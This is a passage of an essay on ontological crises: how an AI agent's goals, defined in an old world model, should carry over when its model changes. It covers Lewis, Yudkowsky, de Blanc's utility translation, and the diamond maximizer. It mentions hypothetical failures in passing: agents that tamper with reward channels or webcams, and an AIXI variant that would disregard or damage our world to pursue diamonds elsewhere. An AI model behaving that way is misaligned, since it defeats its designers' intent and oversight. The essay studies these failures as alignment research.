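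Studying the word "heat" may not settle the weights. Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, discusses a similar case, since people also have a rough shared theory of what colours are. Something that fits the theory imperfectly is an imperfect deserver of the name "red", but it may deserve the name well enough. He thinks there are limits, and that we can't say, for example, that colours vanish when nobody is looking. But nobody has written the theory down, so there is no sharp way to tell which parts are non-negotiable, and he doesn't think there is a hidden fact that settles it either.

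If so, the agent can't discover the right weights by studying usage more carefully. Even if usage did settle them, they would be weights for applying a word, and what people call something can differ from what they value, as it did with the poisoned water. When "heat" states a goal, giving a clause more weight means caring more about what it describes, so choosing the weights and threshold is partly choosing what the agent should value.

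A designer might try to avoid the threshold by giving each candidate a share of the original value in proportion to its score. Suppose the agent valued a warm house at 10 and a new barn at 9 before it learned physics. Molecular motion scores 7 out of 9, so the agent now values a warm house at about 7.8 and builds the barn instead. Its preference has reversed because it learned that heat is not a fluid, although the house is just as warm as before. An all-or-nothing rule avoids this reversal, but it gives the full value to a candidate just above the threshold and none to one just below it.

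### Phlogiston and oxygen

Chemists of the same period explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. They held that a burning body releases its phlogiston into the air, and that once the air has absorbed as much as it can hold, flames go out and animals suffocate. On the modern account, a burning body takes oxygen out of the air. Lewis judged in 1970 that the phlogiston theory comes nowhere near being realized, and that we say without hesitation that there is no phlogiston.

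Suppose engineers had told an agent to keep the phlogiston in a workshop low so that people could breathe. If the agent looks for the real substance that plays the most similar part in burning, rusting and breathing, it will find oxygen and keep that low, which is the opposite of what the workers need. Oxygen is a much worse replacement for phlogiston than molecular motion was for caloric, because burning, rusting and breathing take in oxygen but were thought to release phlogiston.

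Lack of oxygen is a better candidate. Air in which something has burned is short of oxygen, and a body that has burned completely can't take up any more. So a lack of oxygen passes, in a sense, from the body to the air. This fits most of what chemists believed about phlogiston, except that they thought it was a substance, and a lack isn't one. An agent that put little weight on phlogiston being a substance could say that it exists after all, and would keep the workshop's air breathable.

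Few people would choose those weights for the *word* "phlogiston", and the agent doesn't need to. It can agree with Lewis that phlogiston doesn't exist and still conclude that it should keep oxygen levels up, because its engineers wanted breathable air. So a goal term may name nothing even when there is an obvious way to keep pursuing the goal. This also explains how chemists could give up "caloric" and keep "heat". Molecular motion was the leading candidate for both words, but people had used "heat" long before anyone theorized that it was a fluid, while chemists coined "caloric" for that fluid.

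### A theory that changes in steps

An agent's theory of heat may change many times. Lewis considers two policies for what a theoretical term means after its theory is revised. The term could take its meaning from whichever version of the theory people currently accept, or it could keep its original meaning.

The first policy would lead to drift. Suppose an agent always compares its new theory with the last one, and treats the new theory as still about heat if clauses worth at least 6 of the 9 points survive. Its first revision replaces the clause worth 3. The second replaces a clause worth 2 and one worth 1, and the third replaces the remaining two, which are worth 3 together. Each time, 6 points survive, so the agent accepts every revision. After the third, none of the original clauses is left, and the agent might be pursuing something that doesn't warm anybody.

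The second policy would stop this, because the agent would compare each new theory with the original one. Lewis points out that, surprisingly, a historian of physics would then know more about the meaning of "electron" than a working physicist. An agent would likewise need a record of the original theory behind its goal term. This policy works only if the rule allows near-realizations, since once we correct a theory even slightly, we believe the original is strictly false.

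Lewis doesn't choose between the policies. He hopes the truth lies in between but says he doesn't know what an intermediate position would look like. The argument for the original theory seems stronger for a goal term. If the meaning of a physicist's term drifts, little harm is done as long as colleagues understand each other, but if the meaning of a goal term drifts, the agent acts differently.

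### The agent that valued warmth

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the outside world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves, as people want their friends to be happy and not just to seem happy. Then scientists find that heat is disordered kinetic energy. Imagining fast-moving particles doesn't make anyone feel warm, so some members of the species may be horrified and say that heat never existed.

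Yudkowsky recommends that they go on valuing heat, now understood as moving particles. His principle is that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X unless other considerations change this. He compares the principle to the rule that a new scientific theory must still predict that the sun appears to rise each morning. After the discovery, a warm summer should still be better than a cold winter.

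He distinguishes three agents. The first is confused about whether to value heat and wants to resolve the confusion. The second has erased its feelings about warmth, and doesn't value heat or want to. The third values disordered kinetic energy the way the confused agent valued warmth. The second and third agents are both coherent, and neither would choose to become the other, so the confused agent's desire to be coherent doesn't determine which of them it should become.

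So the argument has to appeal to the feelings the confused agent still has. Yudkowsky accepts this and thinks the same is true of the opposing argument. The agent that has dropped warmth won't be persuaded to take it up again, but that is no reason for an undecided agent to drop warmth too.

Wei Dai, who often writes on decision theory, raised a related question about people in a 2012 LessWrong post. He describes a robot that collects spare change, with a utility function defined over everyday objects. When a prankster replaces its world model with particle physics, the function can't handle the new input, and the robot crashes. People who study particle physics still pick up coins, but Dai suggests that our puzzles about selfishness, and about pain and pleasure, may be ontological crises of our own. He isn't sure we have a way to solve them.

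Yudkowsky's account suggests why the coins are no trouble. He thinks human emotions attach to an inborn picture of the world, in which warmth is a basic quality, and don't automatically attach to what we learn from physics. People therefore keep the inborn picture alongside the scientific one and can take their time trying to match the two. He even thinks it lucky that people can't rewrite their own minds, since someone who has talked himself into not caring about warmth still has the feelings and may later realize his mistake. An artificial agent that overwrites its old world model, or edits its own goals, may be unable to correct such a mistake.

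### Whether transfer should be the default

Yudkowsky's best argument is that "there is no such thing as heat" contains a hidden value judgement. Physicists have shown that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe, but it follows that nobody should care about heat only if we add that only basic ingredients can be valuable. That premise has little to recommend it once stated openly, since hardly anyone would stop caring about their socks on learning that socks are woven threads.

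This defeats one argument for dropping the value, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent should transfer it. The principle applies when X turns out to consist of Y, and the weights were needed to decide whether heat consists of kinetic energy. An agent with the second set of weights would deny that heat consists of moving molecules, and could collect charge without violating the principle. The principle therefore helps only after the agent has decided that some candidate is near enough.

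Yudkowsky also appeals to the idea that it isn't sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. That would be a strong consideration if the agent cared only about warmth, because losing that goal would leave it no reason to prefer one action to another. But an agent with several goals can drop one and pursue the others. The village agent might also want full granaries, and giving up on heat would leave it more time for grain, so this argument gives it no reason to keep both goals.

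Another test is to imagine growing up knowing the truth, with nobody suggesting that it was upsetting. Somebody who had always known that heat was kinetic energy would probably value it without hesitation. The test doesn't always favour transfer. Somebody who had always known that there were no ghosts would probably not grow up wanting to please their ancestors' ghosts, or looking for the nearest physical substitute. The result also depends on how we imagine the upbringing, since a child whose parents were indifferent to warmth might grow up indifferent to kinetic energy too.

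Even a successful transfer can go wrong in situations that nobody had in mind. The disordered kinetic energy of a body of water is roughly proportional to its mass and to its temperature above absolute zero, about −273 °C. So 1,200 litres of water at 5 °C contain about 7% more disordered kinetic energy than 1,000 litres at 40 °C, and an agent that maximises this energy would choose the larger, colder bath. The goal term would keep its referent, but the villagers would not get the warmth they wanted. The caloric theory had a similar weakness, since a big cold lake would have held plenty of caloric. But the new definition gives the agent an exact quantity to maximise, so the difference between warming people and storing energy begins to matter.

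Under the opposite policy, an agent that kept only the role "warms the skin" might rub people with chilli, which causes a burning feeling without raising anyone's temperature. Yudkowsky discusses a species that had always lumped the heat of peppers together with the heat of fires. By default, he says, it might recognise two physical kinds of valuable warmth, or it might change how it feels about one of them after learning how different they are. Lewis's rule gives the name to the single nearest candidate. That is reasonable for naming things, but there is no reason why only one thing should be valuable.

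### Going back past the false theory

There is a third option besides transferring a value and dropping it. Suppose someone enjoyed warmth, then learned the caloric theory and came to believe that caloric was what made warmth good. When the theory fails, they could look for the thing most like caloric, which Yudkowsky suggests might be electricity. The agent with the second weights in effect did this. The person could also give up on warmth altogether. But it would make more sense to go back to the attitude they had before they learned about caloric and ask what it was about.

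Yudkowsky's serious example is divine command theory, the view that for something to be good is for God to want it. Someone who holds this view and then stops believing in God can despair, apply the theory to whatever is most like God, or go back to the moral feelings that made the theory appealing. All three responses are coherent, but he expects a confused person to find the last most attractive. The theory would have to change a lot to survive, while the feelings need much less adjustment.

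Going back isn't always possible. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born feeling that whatever the Hive Queen commands is right, because she knows everything. If they find out that she doesn't, they have no earlier attitude to return to. They might decide to obey queens who know a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible.

It is not always desirable either. His character Alice believes in private property, and begins to worry when she learns that property is made of atoms and that her body constantly exchanges some of its atoms with the air. Her belief never depended on a mistake about atoms, so she has little reason to rebuild her whole view from scratch. She can say that people can own changing collections of atoms.

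The village agent is more like the aliens than like the person who had always enjoyed warmth. If its engineers wrote the caloric theory into its first utility function, the agent never had an earlier attitude. The engineers did, though, and they could have recorded why they included each clause. They included "warms the skin" because the villagers were cold, and "is a fluid" because they believed that heat was a fluid. When that belief turns out to be false, the agent can delete "is a fluid" and keep "warms the skin", which expresses a wish. If it also deletes "is conserved" for the same reason, molecular motion scores 7 out of 7.

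This procedure wouldn't be safe for every goal. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have helped people conclude that slavery is wrong, partly through beliefs about souls that he regards as false. An agent that deleted every value with a mistaken belief in its history might delete some of its best ones. But he also observes that people are bad at constructing moral theories, and that many of the theories they hold are incoherent or evil. He doesn't settle which values to delete.

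### The view that the term names nothing

Error theorists about a subject hold that statements about it aim at the truth but are never true, because the things they mention don't exist. Almost everybody is an error theorist about phlogiston and ghosts, as *Error theory* remarks. The controversial case is morality, where the best-known error theorist is J. L. Mackie.

The argument usually has two steps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains. The first is the conceptual claim that calling an act wrong commits people to something in particular, which for Mackie was an objective demand that applies whatever anybody wants. The second is the claim that no such thing exists. In terms of the heat example, Mackie makes one clause compulsory and then argues that no candidate satisfies it.

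Critics have attacked both steps. *The error in the error theory* (2008) agrees that nothing has absolute authority, but denies that moral judgements essentially presuppose it, and so disputes whether the authority clause belongs in the definition. It argues that even if people commonly assume morality has such authority, the assumption isn't part of what makes moral claims true or false. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*, questions the claim that nothing satisfies the clause. The error theorist Richard Joyce argues from the assumption that the world contains only physical facts, and Jaquet gives reasons to reject that restriction.

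The dispute about the first step is hard to resolve because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia acknowledges, philosophers have no accepted method for deciding which commitments of a concept are non-negotiable. It quotes Lewis, who in 1989 gave up on a single answer. He thought Mackie was right, strictly speaking, that there are no genuine values, but he added, "Loosely speaking, the name may go to a claimant that deserves it imperfectly." He considered the choice mainly a matter of temperament, and his own led him to keep the word "value" for something that depends on people's dispositions.

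If Lewis is right, a village agent with a high threshold would conclude that heat doesn't exist, and better reasoning wouldn't prevent this error theory, because it is as defensible as the opposite view. The engineers might still regret building the agent. They could set the threshold themselves, and a low one would make the agent less likely to abandon its goal but more likely to accept a poor substitute, as the phlogiston agent did when it settled on oxygen. Since a substitute can do harm, perhaps the agent should need a higher score to act on a new candidate than to ask the engineers about one.

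Error theorists also disagree about what to do next. Abolitionists want people to more or less stop using moral language, while fictionalists want to keep using it without asserting that it is true, as people do when they talk about characters in a novel. An abolitionist about heat would let the village fires go out. A fictionalist would keep them burning as if heat existed, but would need another goal, such as keeping the villagers alive, to explain why that was worth doing.

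## A corridor with an extra square: translating a utility function by its structure

To apply Lewis's method for defining theoretical terms, someone must write out the old theory and decide how much each clause matters. But an artificial agent may already hold its theory in an exact form, as the probabilities it uses to make predictions. A program could then search the new theory for the nearest match. De Blanc (2011) proposed the first formal procedure of this kind in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys problems facing agents that are part of the world they model, cites his paper for the term "ontological crisis".

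De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It works out temperature from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not include atoms, and the agent no longer knows which states to prefer.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensor inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way, maximising the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about the region itself, and an agent that cares only about a signal may tamper with it. He also sets aside agents that never abandon their first ontology, since he thinks they wouldn't be very powerful.

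### States, actions and readings

De Blanc works with finite state models. Such a model has a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a new state, and the agent's sensors give a reading. Two kinds of matrix describe the model:

- A transition matrix for each action gives the probability of each next state, depending on the current state.
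- An output matrix gives the probability of each sensor reading, depending on the current state.

The utility function U gives a number to each state of the old model, O₀, so an agent that adopts a new model, O₁, needs a map φ from the states of O₁ to those of O₀. De Blanc's φ is stochastic, meaning it translates each new state into probabilities over old states. The new utility function, U∘φ, averages the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. If φ gives probability 0.3 to an old state worth 1 and the rest to states worth 0, the new state is worth 0.3.

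To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse. He then looks for the pair of maps that minimises the sum of four mismatches:

1. **New transitions.** For each action, compare the new model's prediction with the prediction the agent gets by translating the state into the old model, applying the old transition matrix and translating the result back.
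2. **New readings.** Compare the readings the new model predicts with those the old model predicts for the translated state.
3. **Old transitions.** Make the same comparison of transitions with the two models exchanged.
4. **Old readings.** Make the same comparison of readings with the two models exchanged.

He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This number is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and becomes large when the approximate distribution gives a low probability to something the true one makes likely. In symbols, with T for transition matrices, A for output matrices and *x* for actions, the sum is:

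Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two terms for readings, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows his description in words.)

### Four squares become five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. Its sensors tell it whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

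De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search can stop at a solution that small changes don't improve but that isn't the best overall, so he ran it ten times. The table shows the φ from the best run, with the resulting utilities in the last row.

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
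|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old square 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old square 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old square 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old square 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **New utility** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new corridor corresponds to an end of the old one, and the new middle square is split almost equally between the two old squares that were not ends. The agent should therefore stand at the new right end, which de Blanc thought was the most plausible answer. He also considered the fourth square, because the corridor is longer than expected, but thought this stretched plausibility.

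De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. His figures support this for the ends of the corridor, but the new middle square comes back as itself with probability only 0.276 and usually comes back as one of its neighbours. The loss doesn't matter for this agent because it assigns zero utility to all three squares. An agent that wanted to stand on the exact middle square couldn't have stated that goal in the old model.

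### Why this keeps the role

De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. A new state inherits an old state's value because it responds to actions in the same way and produces the same readings. For instance, the right end is the place where moving right has no effect and the sensor shows "right end", so the agent values whatever fits that description in the new model.

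The procedure resembles Lewis's. The matrices correspond to the postulate, the hidden states to the terms to be defined, and the actions and readings to the words we already understand. The sum of mismatches measures how near a realization is, so the designer doesn't have to weight the clauses by hand. But the formula still weights them, because a mismatch in readings counts as much as a mismatch in the effects of one action. If an agent had twenty actions, the readings would get relatively little weight.

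The old right end of the corridor and the new one are the same place, so this example doesn't distinguish keeping the role from keeping the referent. Suppose instead that the corridor really did have four squares until last night, when a builder added a fifth on the right. The agent's new matrices are the same as in the first case, so φ is the same too, and the agent goes to the fifth square. An agent that kept the referent would stay on the fourth, the place its goal was about. De Blanc's method can't produce that answer, because the matrices describe only how the corridor works now, not its history.

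### Two states that behave alike

De Blanc's formula gives his method a blind spot that he does not discuss. Suppose an old model of a lake has three states: empty, full of H2O, and full of the lookalike XYZ. Waiting leaves the lake as it is, and draining it always leaves it empty. Filling an empty lake gives H2O or XYZ with equal probability, and filling a full one changes nothing. The sensor shows only "empty" or "full". The engineers want H2O, so U is 1 for that state and 0 for the other two.

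Swapping the two full states throughout the old model leaves every transition matrix unchanged, because the two liquids persist and drain in the same way and are equally likely to result from filling. The output matrix is also unchanged, because both states produce the output "full".

Exchanging H2O and XYZ in any pair of maps φ and φ⁻¹ between the old model and a new one leaves all four mismatches unchanged, because the exchange does not affect the old matrices. So if one pair of maps is the best, the exchanged pair is equally good. But a new state that the original φ translated into H2O is worth 1 under that φ and 0 under the exchanged one.

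This happens even when the new model is just the old one with new labels. Two translations are then perfect, one that makes the agent protect H2O and one that makes it replace H2O with XYZ. More hill climbing can't help, because both have a total mismatch of zero. Lewis would conclude from such a tie that the old terms name nothing, but de Blanc's program would return whichever translation it found.

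The result is different if the new model has a single state for a full lake. *AI in a vat* (2025), a paper on efficient world models, proves that an agent can merge states when they give the same outputs and lead to equivalent states. The H2O and XYZ states satisfy this condition. The mismatch is then lowest when φ translates "full" into H2O or XYZ with probability one half each, so a full lake is worth 0.5 whatever it contains. The agent loses its reason to prefer H2O merely by adopting a smaller model that predicts its readings equally well.

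H2O and XYZ fill the same role in the matrices, but the engineers' utility function treated them differently, so their goal depended on something outside the role. De Blanc's method uses only the role and therefore can't preserve that goal, but this doesn't show that it keeps the role badly.

Any difference in behaviour would break the tie. If both models contain a common liquid and a rare one, and filling produces the common one nine times out of ten, then pairing the old common liquid with the new rare one causes a mismatch of about 1.76 in each direction, so the method pairs common with common. An agent that valued H2O, the common liquid in the old model, will therefore value the common liquid in the new model, even if that turns out to be XYZ. People who accept that water would be XYZ if our lakes held XYZ may welcome this result, but engineers who had H2O specifically in mind would not.

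A sensor that reacted to the liquid's composition would also break the tie, but de Blanc assumes that the sensors and actions never change. He leaves open how to handle replaced sensors and actions, models whose time steps differ in length, and models with continuous states. He calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. He also suggests that a programmer could translate the utility function into many candidate ontologies before turning the agent on. This would let engineers check for ties in advance, at least in models small enough to understand.

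### What later proposals preserve

Colthurst (2013) replied to de Blanc in an essay on LessWrong. He thinks φ is usually easier to find than de Blanc assumes, because evidence that makes a scientist change theories normally also shows how the theories are related. His main objection is to U∘φ. Suppose an agent thinks it lives on a line with positions 0 to 9 and wants to be as far along as possible, so U(x) = x. It then finds there are 100 positions, and φ groups them in tens. Positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4, and position 50 is worth 5. The agent would have no reason to walk from 40 to 49, although it presumably wants to.

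A reader of the essay pointed out in a comment that a stochastic φ need not produce such jumps. The corridor is an example. If the agent had valued the four old squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3, de Blanc's φ would give the five new squares values of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3, which rise with every step, although not evenly.

Colthurst would instead choose the most plausible new utility function whose average over the new states corresponding to each old state equals that old state's utility. Plausibility depends on a prior over utility functions, which might favour functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple. In the lake example, if the old model had a single state for a full lake, the rule would permit any values for the two liquids that average to that state's utility, and the choice among them would depend on the prior. Colthurst accepts that mathematics won't determine the prior and that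 choosing a good one is the designer's job.

The method in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) preserves a goal term's description. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then searches that model for the variable, such as John Smith's health, that matches a specification in its utility function. A specification that mentions composition could distinguish H2O from XYZ if the learned model has a variable for composition. The paper acknowledges that a specification may match nothing in the model.

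#### Preserving rewards as well as behaviour

Researchers in reinforcement learning face a similar translation problem when they reuse a trained agent in a new task. They describe each task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines an MDP homomorphism as a map from one MDP to another that preserves both the transitions and the rewards. *ASPECT* (2026) uses such a map from new states to old ones, and calls two tasks analogous if one exists.

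Exact matches are rare, so *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a distance between states of different MDPs and uses it to analyse how well a policy transfers. *BIFROST* (2026) points out that such methods assume direct access to the underlying states, and tries to relax this assumption by learning a representation from data paired across the two domains.

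An MDP homomorphism would rule out the harmful exchange of H2O and XYZ, because the two have different rewards, but only if the new model already contains those rewards. An agent in an ontological crisis has lost this information, since it doesn't know what the new states are worth. If engineers keep sending it rewards from outside, it can relearn the values, but then it depends on the kind of signal de Blanc wanted to avoid.

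*RoleWorld* (2026) transfers knowledge of how a world works but does not translate a utility function. It keeps functional roles and their transition rules fixed, takes its first guess about what fills each role from the old world, and refines that guess as it interacts with the new one. This is close to keeping the role in our sense. The paper also notes that a finite record of behaviour need not determine a unique division into roles. It proposes further controlled interaction, which would help in many cases but could not separate two states that respond identically to every action.

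#### Preserving concepts

Another approach is to ask which concepts will survive a change of model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables, which the agents infer rather than observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when the first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's variables, whatever those are. The two agents could be the same agent before and after a crisis.

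Their answer has two conditions. Mediation means the observations are independent of one another once we know the variable. Redundancy means each observation alone determines the variable. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature approximately satisfies both conditions for chunks that are far apart. Every chunk has the same temperature, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one chunk from the details of another.

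Redundancy is necessary because the new model could use the first observation as its latent variable. The old variable would then be a function of the new one only if the first observation determined it. The same argument applies to the second observation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the two conditions together are also sufficient, and that the result holds approximately when the conditions do.

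The theorem helps with de Blanc's thermostat. If the quantum model and the classical one agree about two distant chunks of gas, and the quantum model's variables explain the connection between them, the agent can calculate temperature from those variables without needing a counterpart for each atom. The theorem doesn't help with the lake, because the reading "full" doesn't determine which liquid is present. It also applies only to observations that both models predict in the same way. Agents often change models because the old one predicted badly. In the corridor, for example, the old model predicted that three moves from the left end would bring the agent to the right end, and they didn't.

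The theory of condensation, which Eisenstat introduced in 2025, aims at a similar guarantee for whole sets of concepts. According to the informal summary in *elementary condensation*, any two agents that organise the same data well enough will agree on the concepts. *research directions in condensation varieties of objectivity* explains that, under strong conditions, the latent variables of two good models should correspond one to one. Under weaker conditions, a small set of variables in one model determines each variable in the other, so a goal about one old quantity might become a goal about several new ones. The survey asks for less artificial examples and doubts that the colours at different points of a visual scene satisfy the strongest conditions.

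#### Preserving the parts that haven't changed

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, considers an agent that keeps most of its model and revises some of the causal links. He defines the value of *x* given *y* as what *x* adds once *y* is already there: u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y). He argues that an agent's total utility should often be the sum of each variable's value given its direct effects. When the causal model changes, the agent revises only the terms for variables whose direct effects have changed.

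In his medical example, an antibiotic causes symptom relief and sometimes an adverse reaction, and both affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare. If the doctors had left the adverse reaction out of their model and later added it, they would need a value for the reaction itself and new values for its causes, such as the antibiotic and a risk factor. Their values for symptom relief, the hospital stay and welfare would carry over unchanged.

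The method therefore preserves every value that the discovery didn't affect, but somebody still has to supply the new ones. It also assumes that the remaining variables are the same variables as before. An agent whose whole vocabulary has changed would first need de Blanc's φ or something like it.

Vassend's condition allows an agent to keep the referent, however. Under the condition, an agent that knows a variable's direct effects ignores everything else except the variable's causes, so two lakes with identical effects can differ in value because of how they were filled. If the engineers' causal model records that one lake holds the original liquid and that a factory refilled the other, the agent can consistently prefer the original. De Blanc's matrices could also represent this if the engineers used separate states for the two lakes' histories, but the agent could translate the difference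 into a new model only if its readings or transitions contained some trace of that history.

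## Diamond: a goal defined in atoms meets nuclear physics

De Blanc could translate his corridor agent's goal because both of its world models were small tables of numbers. The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment without that restriction, about an agent with unlimited computing power that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* presents writing this agent's program as an unsolved problem.

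Diamond is a useful choice because it has a short definition, carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. An agent told to promote happiness could fail because people can't say exactly what happiness is. If nobody can write the program for diamond either, the complexity of human values can't be the whole difficulty. Arbital also defines the score as the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, with time defined as in relativity. A designer who had never heard of relativity would have written "years" without specifying whose clock to use for a fast-moving diamond.

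In a simpler version of the problem, the agent runs on a computer that nothing else in the universe can affect, and it has no rival agents to outwit. According to Arbital, the main remaining difficulty is connecting the word "diamond" to the agent's world model. The designers might not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, or they might know but still be unable to find the diamonds in the agent's model.

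### Why AIXI can't look for diamonds

AIXI, the theoretical agent that de Blanc used as an example of maximising a reward channel, is the obvious starting point. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and its environment as two programs that exchange symbols. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know which program its environment is, so it considers all of them:

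1. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A program that is ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight.
2. It discards programs that contradict the inputs it has received.
3. For each plan, it works out the total reward that the remaining programs predict, and averages these totals by weight.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the process.

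No real computer could do this, but Hutter also describes a variant, AIXI*tl*, that limits the programs' length and running time.

To build a diamond maximizer, we would replace the reward in step 3 with an amount of diamond. But we only know how to interpret a program's output, which predicts what AIXI's webcam will show. The best program might contain a model of every atom in the room, but its memory has no labels and could use any format. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives an extreme example, in which a program predicts the webcam's images by simulating another universe where an advanced civilization tries to guess AIXI's next input. To find diamonds in that program, a general rule would have to search the civilization's thoughts.

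Rewarding an agent for pictures of diamonds would be easier than rewarding it for diamonds. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, but these still score histories of actions and inputs. An agent that valued webcam pictures of diamonds could tamper with the webcam, and de Blanc raised this objection to reward channels.

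An agent can sometimes have a goal about something it never observes. *Model-based Utility Functions* describes an environment with three on/off variables that cycle through seven combinations, with occasional random deviations. The agent sees two of the variables, and it can switch on a "delusion box" that replaces what it sees with anything it chooses. It scores a point whenever its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed". Two on/off variables have only four combinations, so the agent infers that there is a third, which is the one the description refers to. The agent leaves the delusion box off because replacing its observations would make its guesses worse.

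This works because the agent's models all consist of on/off variables linked by simple rules, and exactly one variable fits the description. AIXI's programs share no such format.

### A universe of classical atoms

Suppose designers who know about atoms but not nuclei require each of the agent's hypotheses to be a simulation that lists the atoms in a universe. A carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The amount of diamond is the number of type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Arbital calls an AIXI restricted to such simulations AIXI-atomic.

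Arbital makes two assumptions that help the agent. First, the simulations include extra rules to cover whatever the designers have seen, because classical atoms don't explain everything physicists had observed by 1900. Second, the agent knows how to convert simulated light striking its webcam into the data it receives. While the evidence fits the simulations, the agent can count the diamonds each action would lead to and choose the best action.

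Then it sees the results of experiments on nuclei. Its reasoning would go as follows:

1. In the simple atomic universes, carbon atoms have no parts. These universes predict the wrong results, so the agent rejects them.
2. A universe of classical atoms could contain an enormous computer, itself built of atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam.
3. AIXI-atomic has no hypothesis on which the universe simply *is* nuclear. The enormous computer is the simplest explanation it has left.
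4. On this explanation, the diamonds that it sees are patterns in the computer's memory. They contain no type-6 objects, so they are worth nothing.
5. Any diamonds that count must be in the universe outside the computer, so the agent chooses the actions that it expects to produce the most diamond there.

Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do, but the agent might try to influence whoever built the computer. It would have no reason to make diamonds in our world, or to avoid damaging our world if the damage seemed to help outside it. Its utility function stays well defined throughout, so the agent has no ontological crisis and nothing prompts it to reconsider its goal.

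### No credence and no value

We could describe AIXI-atomic's mistake as a false belief or as a strange preference. Arbital points out that an agent that assigns zero probability to nuclear worlds acts exactly like one that believes in them but values everything that happens there equally.

Suppose an agent can either build a diamond press or send a message to the owners of the enormous computer. In a nuclear world, the press would make 1,000 tonnes of diamond and the message would produce none. If the computer exists, the press would lead to 2 tonnes of diamond outside it and the message would lead to 5 tonnes. The table gives the expected scores for three agents.

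| Agent | Credence in the nuclear world | Press | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't consider nuclear worlds | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Believes in them but scores them all at zero | 0.999999 | 0.000002 | 0.000005 |
| Believes in them and counts their diamonds | 0.999999 | about 1,000 | 0.000005 |

The second agent's scores are the first agent's divided by a million, so both send the message. Giving nuclear worlds a different constant score would add the same amount to both options, so the choice wouldn't change. The second agent is nearly certain that its world is nuclear, but its decision depends entirely on the one-in-a-million chance that it isn't.

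The designers therefore can't fix AIXI-atomic just by letting it consider nuclear worlds. Those worlds contain no type-6 objects, so the old utility function would return zero for them and the first agent would become the second. The designers also have to specify what counts as diamond in a nuclear world.

### Rebinding "diamond"

The common-sense answer is that the agent should treat a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and a covalent bond as shared electrons, then count diamonds as before. Arbital calls the general problem of getting an agent to do this the utility rebinding problem, and says there isn't yet a candidate formula. De Blanc's map does something similar, but only for small models.

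An agent would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics. A realistic agent can't simulate every atom, so it would think about wings when designing aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds while its beliefs about physics stayed the same. A utility function written for the old representation would then stop working.

Arbital suggests restricting the agent's hypotheses to a format that people can read but that can still describe any world the agent might be in, such as a language of objects, causes and categories. The best hypothesis might then already contain a category for diamond, and the designers would need a rule for finding it. Arbital considers one rule that uses a description and another that uses pictures.

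The description could be "whatever is bonded to four of its like". An agent keeps the role if it searches for this in every outcome it considers. The rule still works after the agent discovers nuclei, because it doesn't mention type 6 or assume that atoms have no parts. But each atom in a silicon crystal is also bonded to four of its like, in the same arrangement as in diamond. Silicon is far more common than carbon in the Earth's crust, so the agent might fill the world with silicon crystals.

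With the other rule, the designers show the agent labelled pictures, and "diamond" means whatever caused them. This keeps the referent, excludes silicon if no picture showed any, and doesn't require the designers to know any physics. But a lamp, a stone and a camera all helped to cause each picture, so the qua problem returns.

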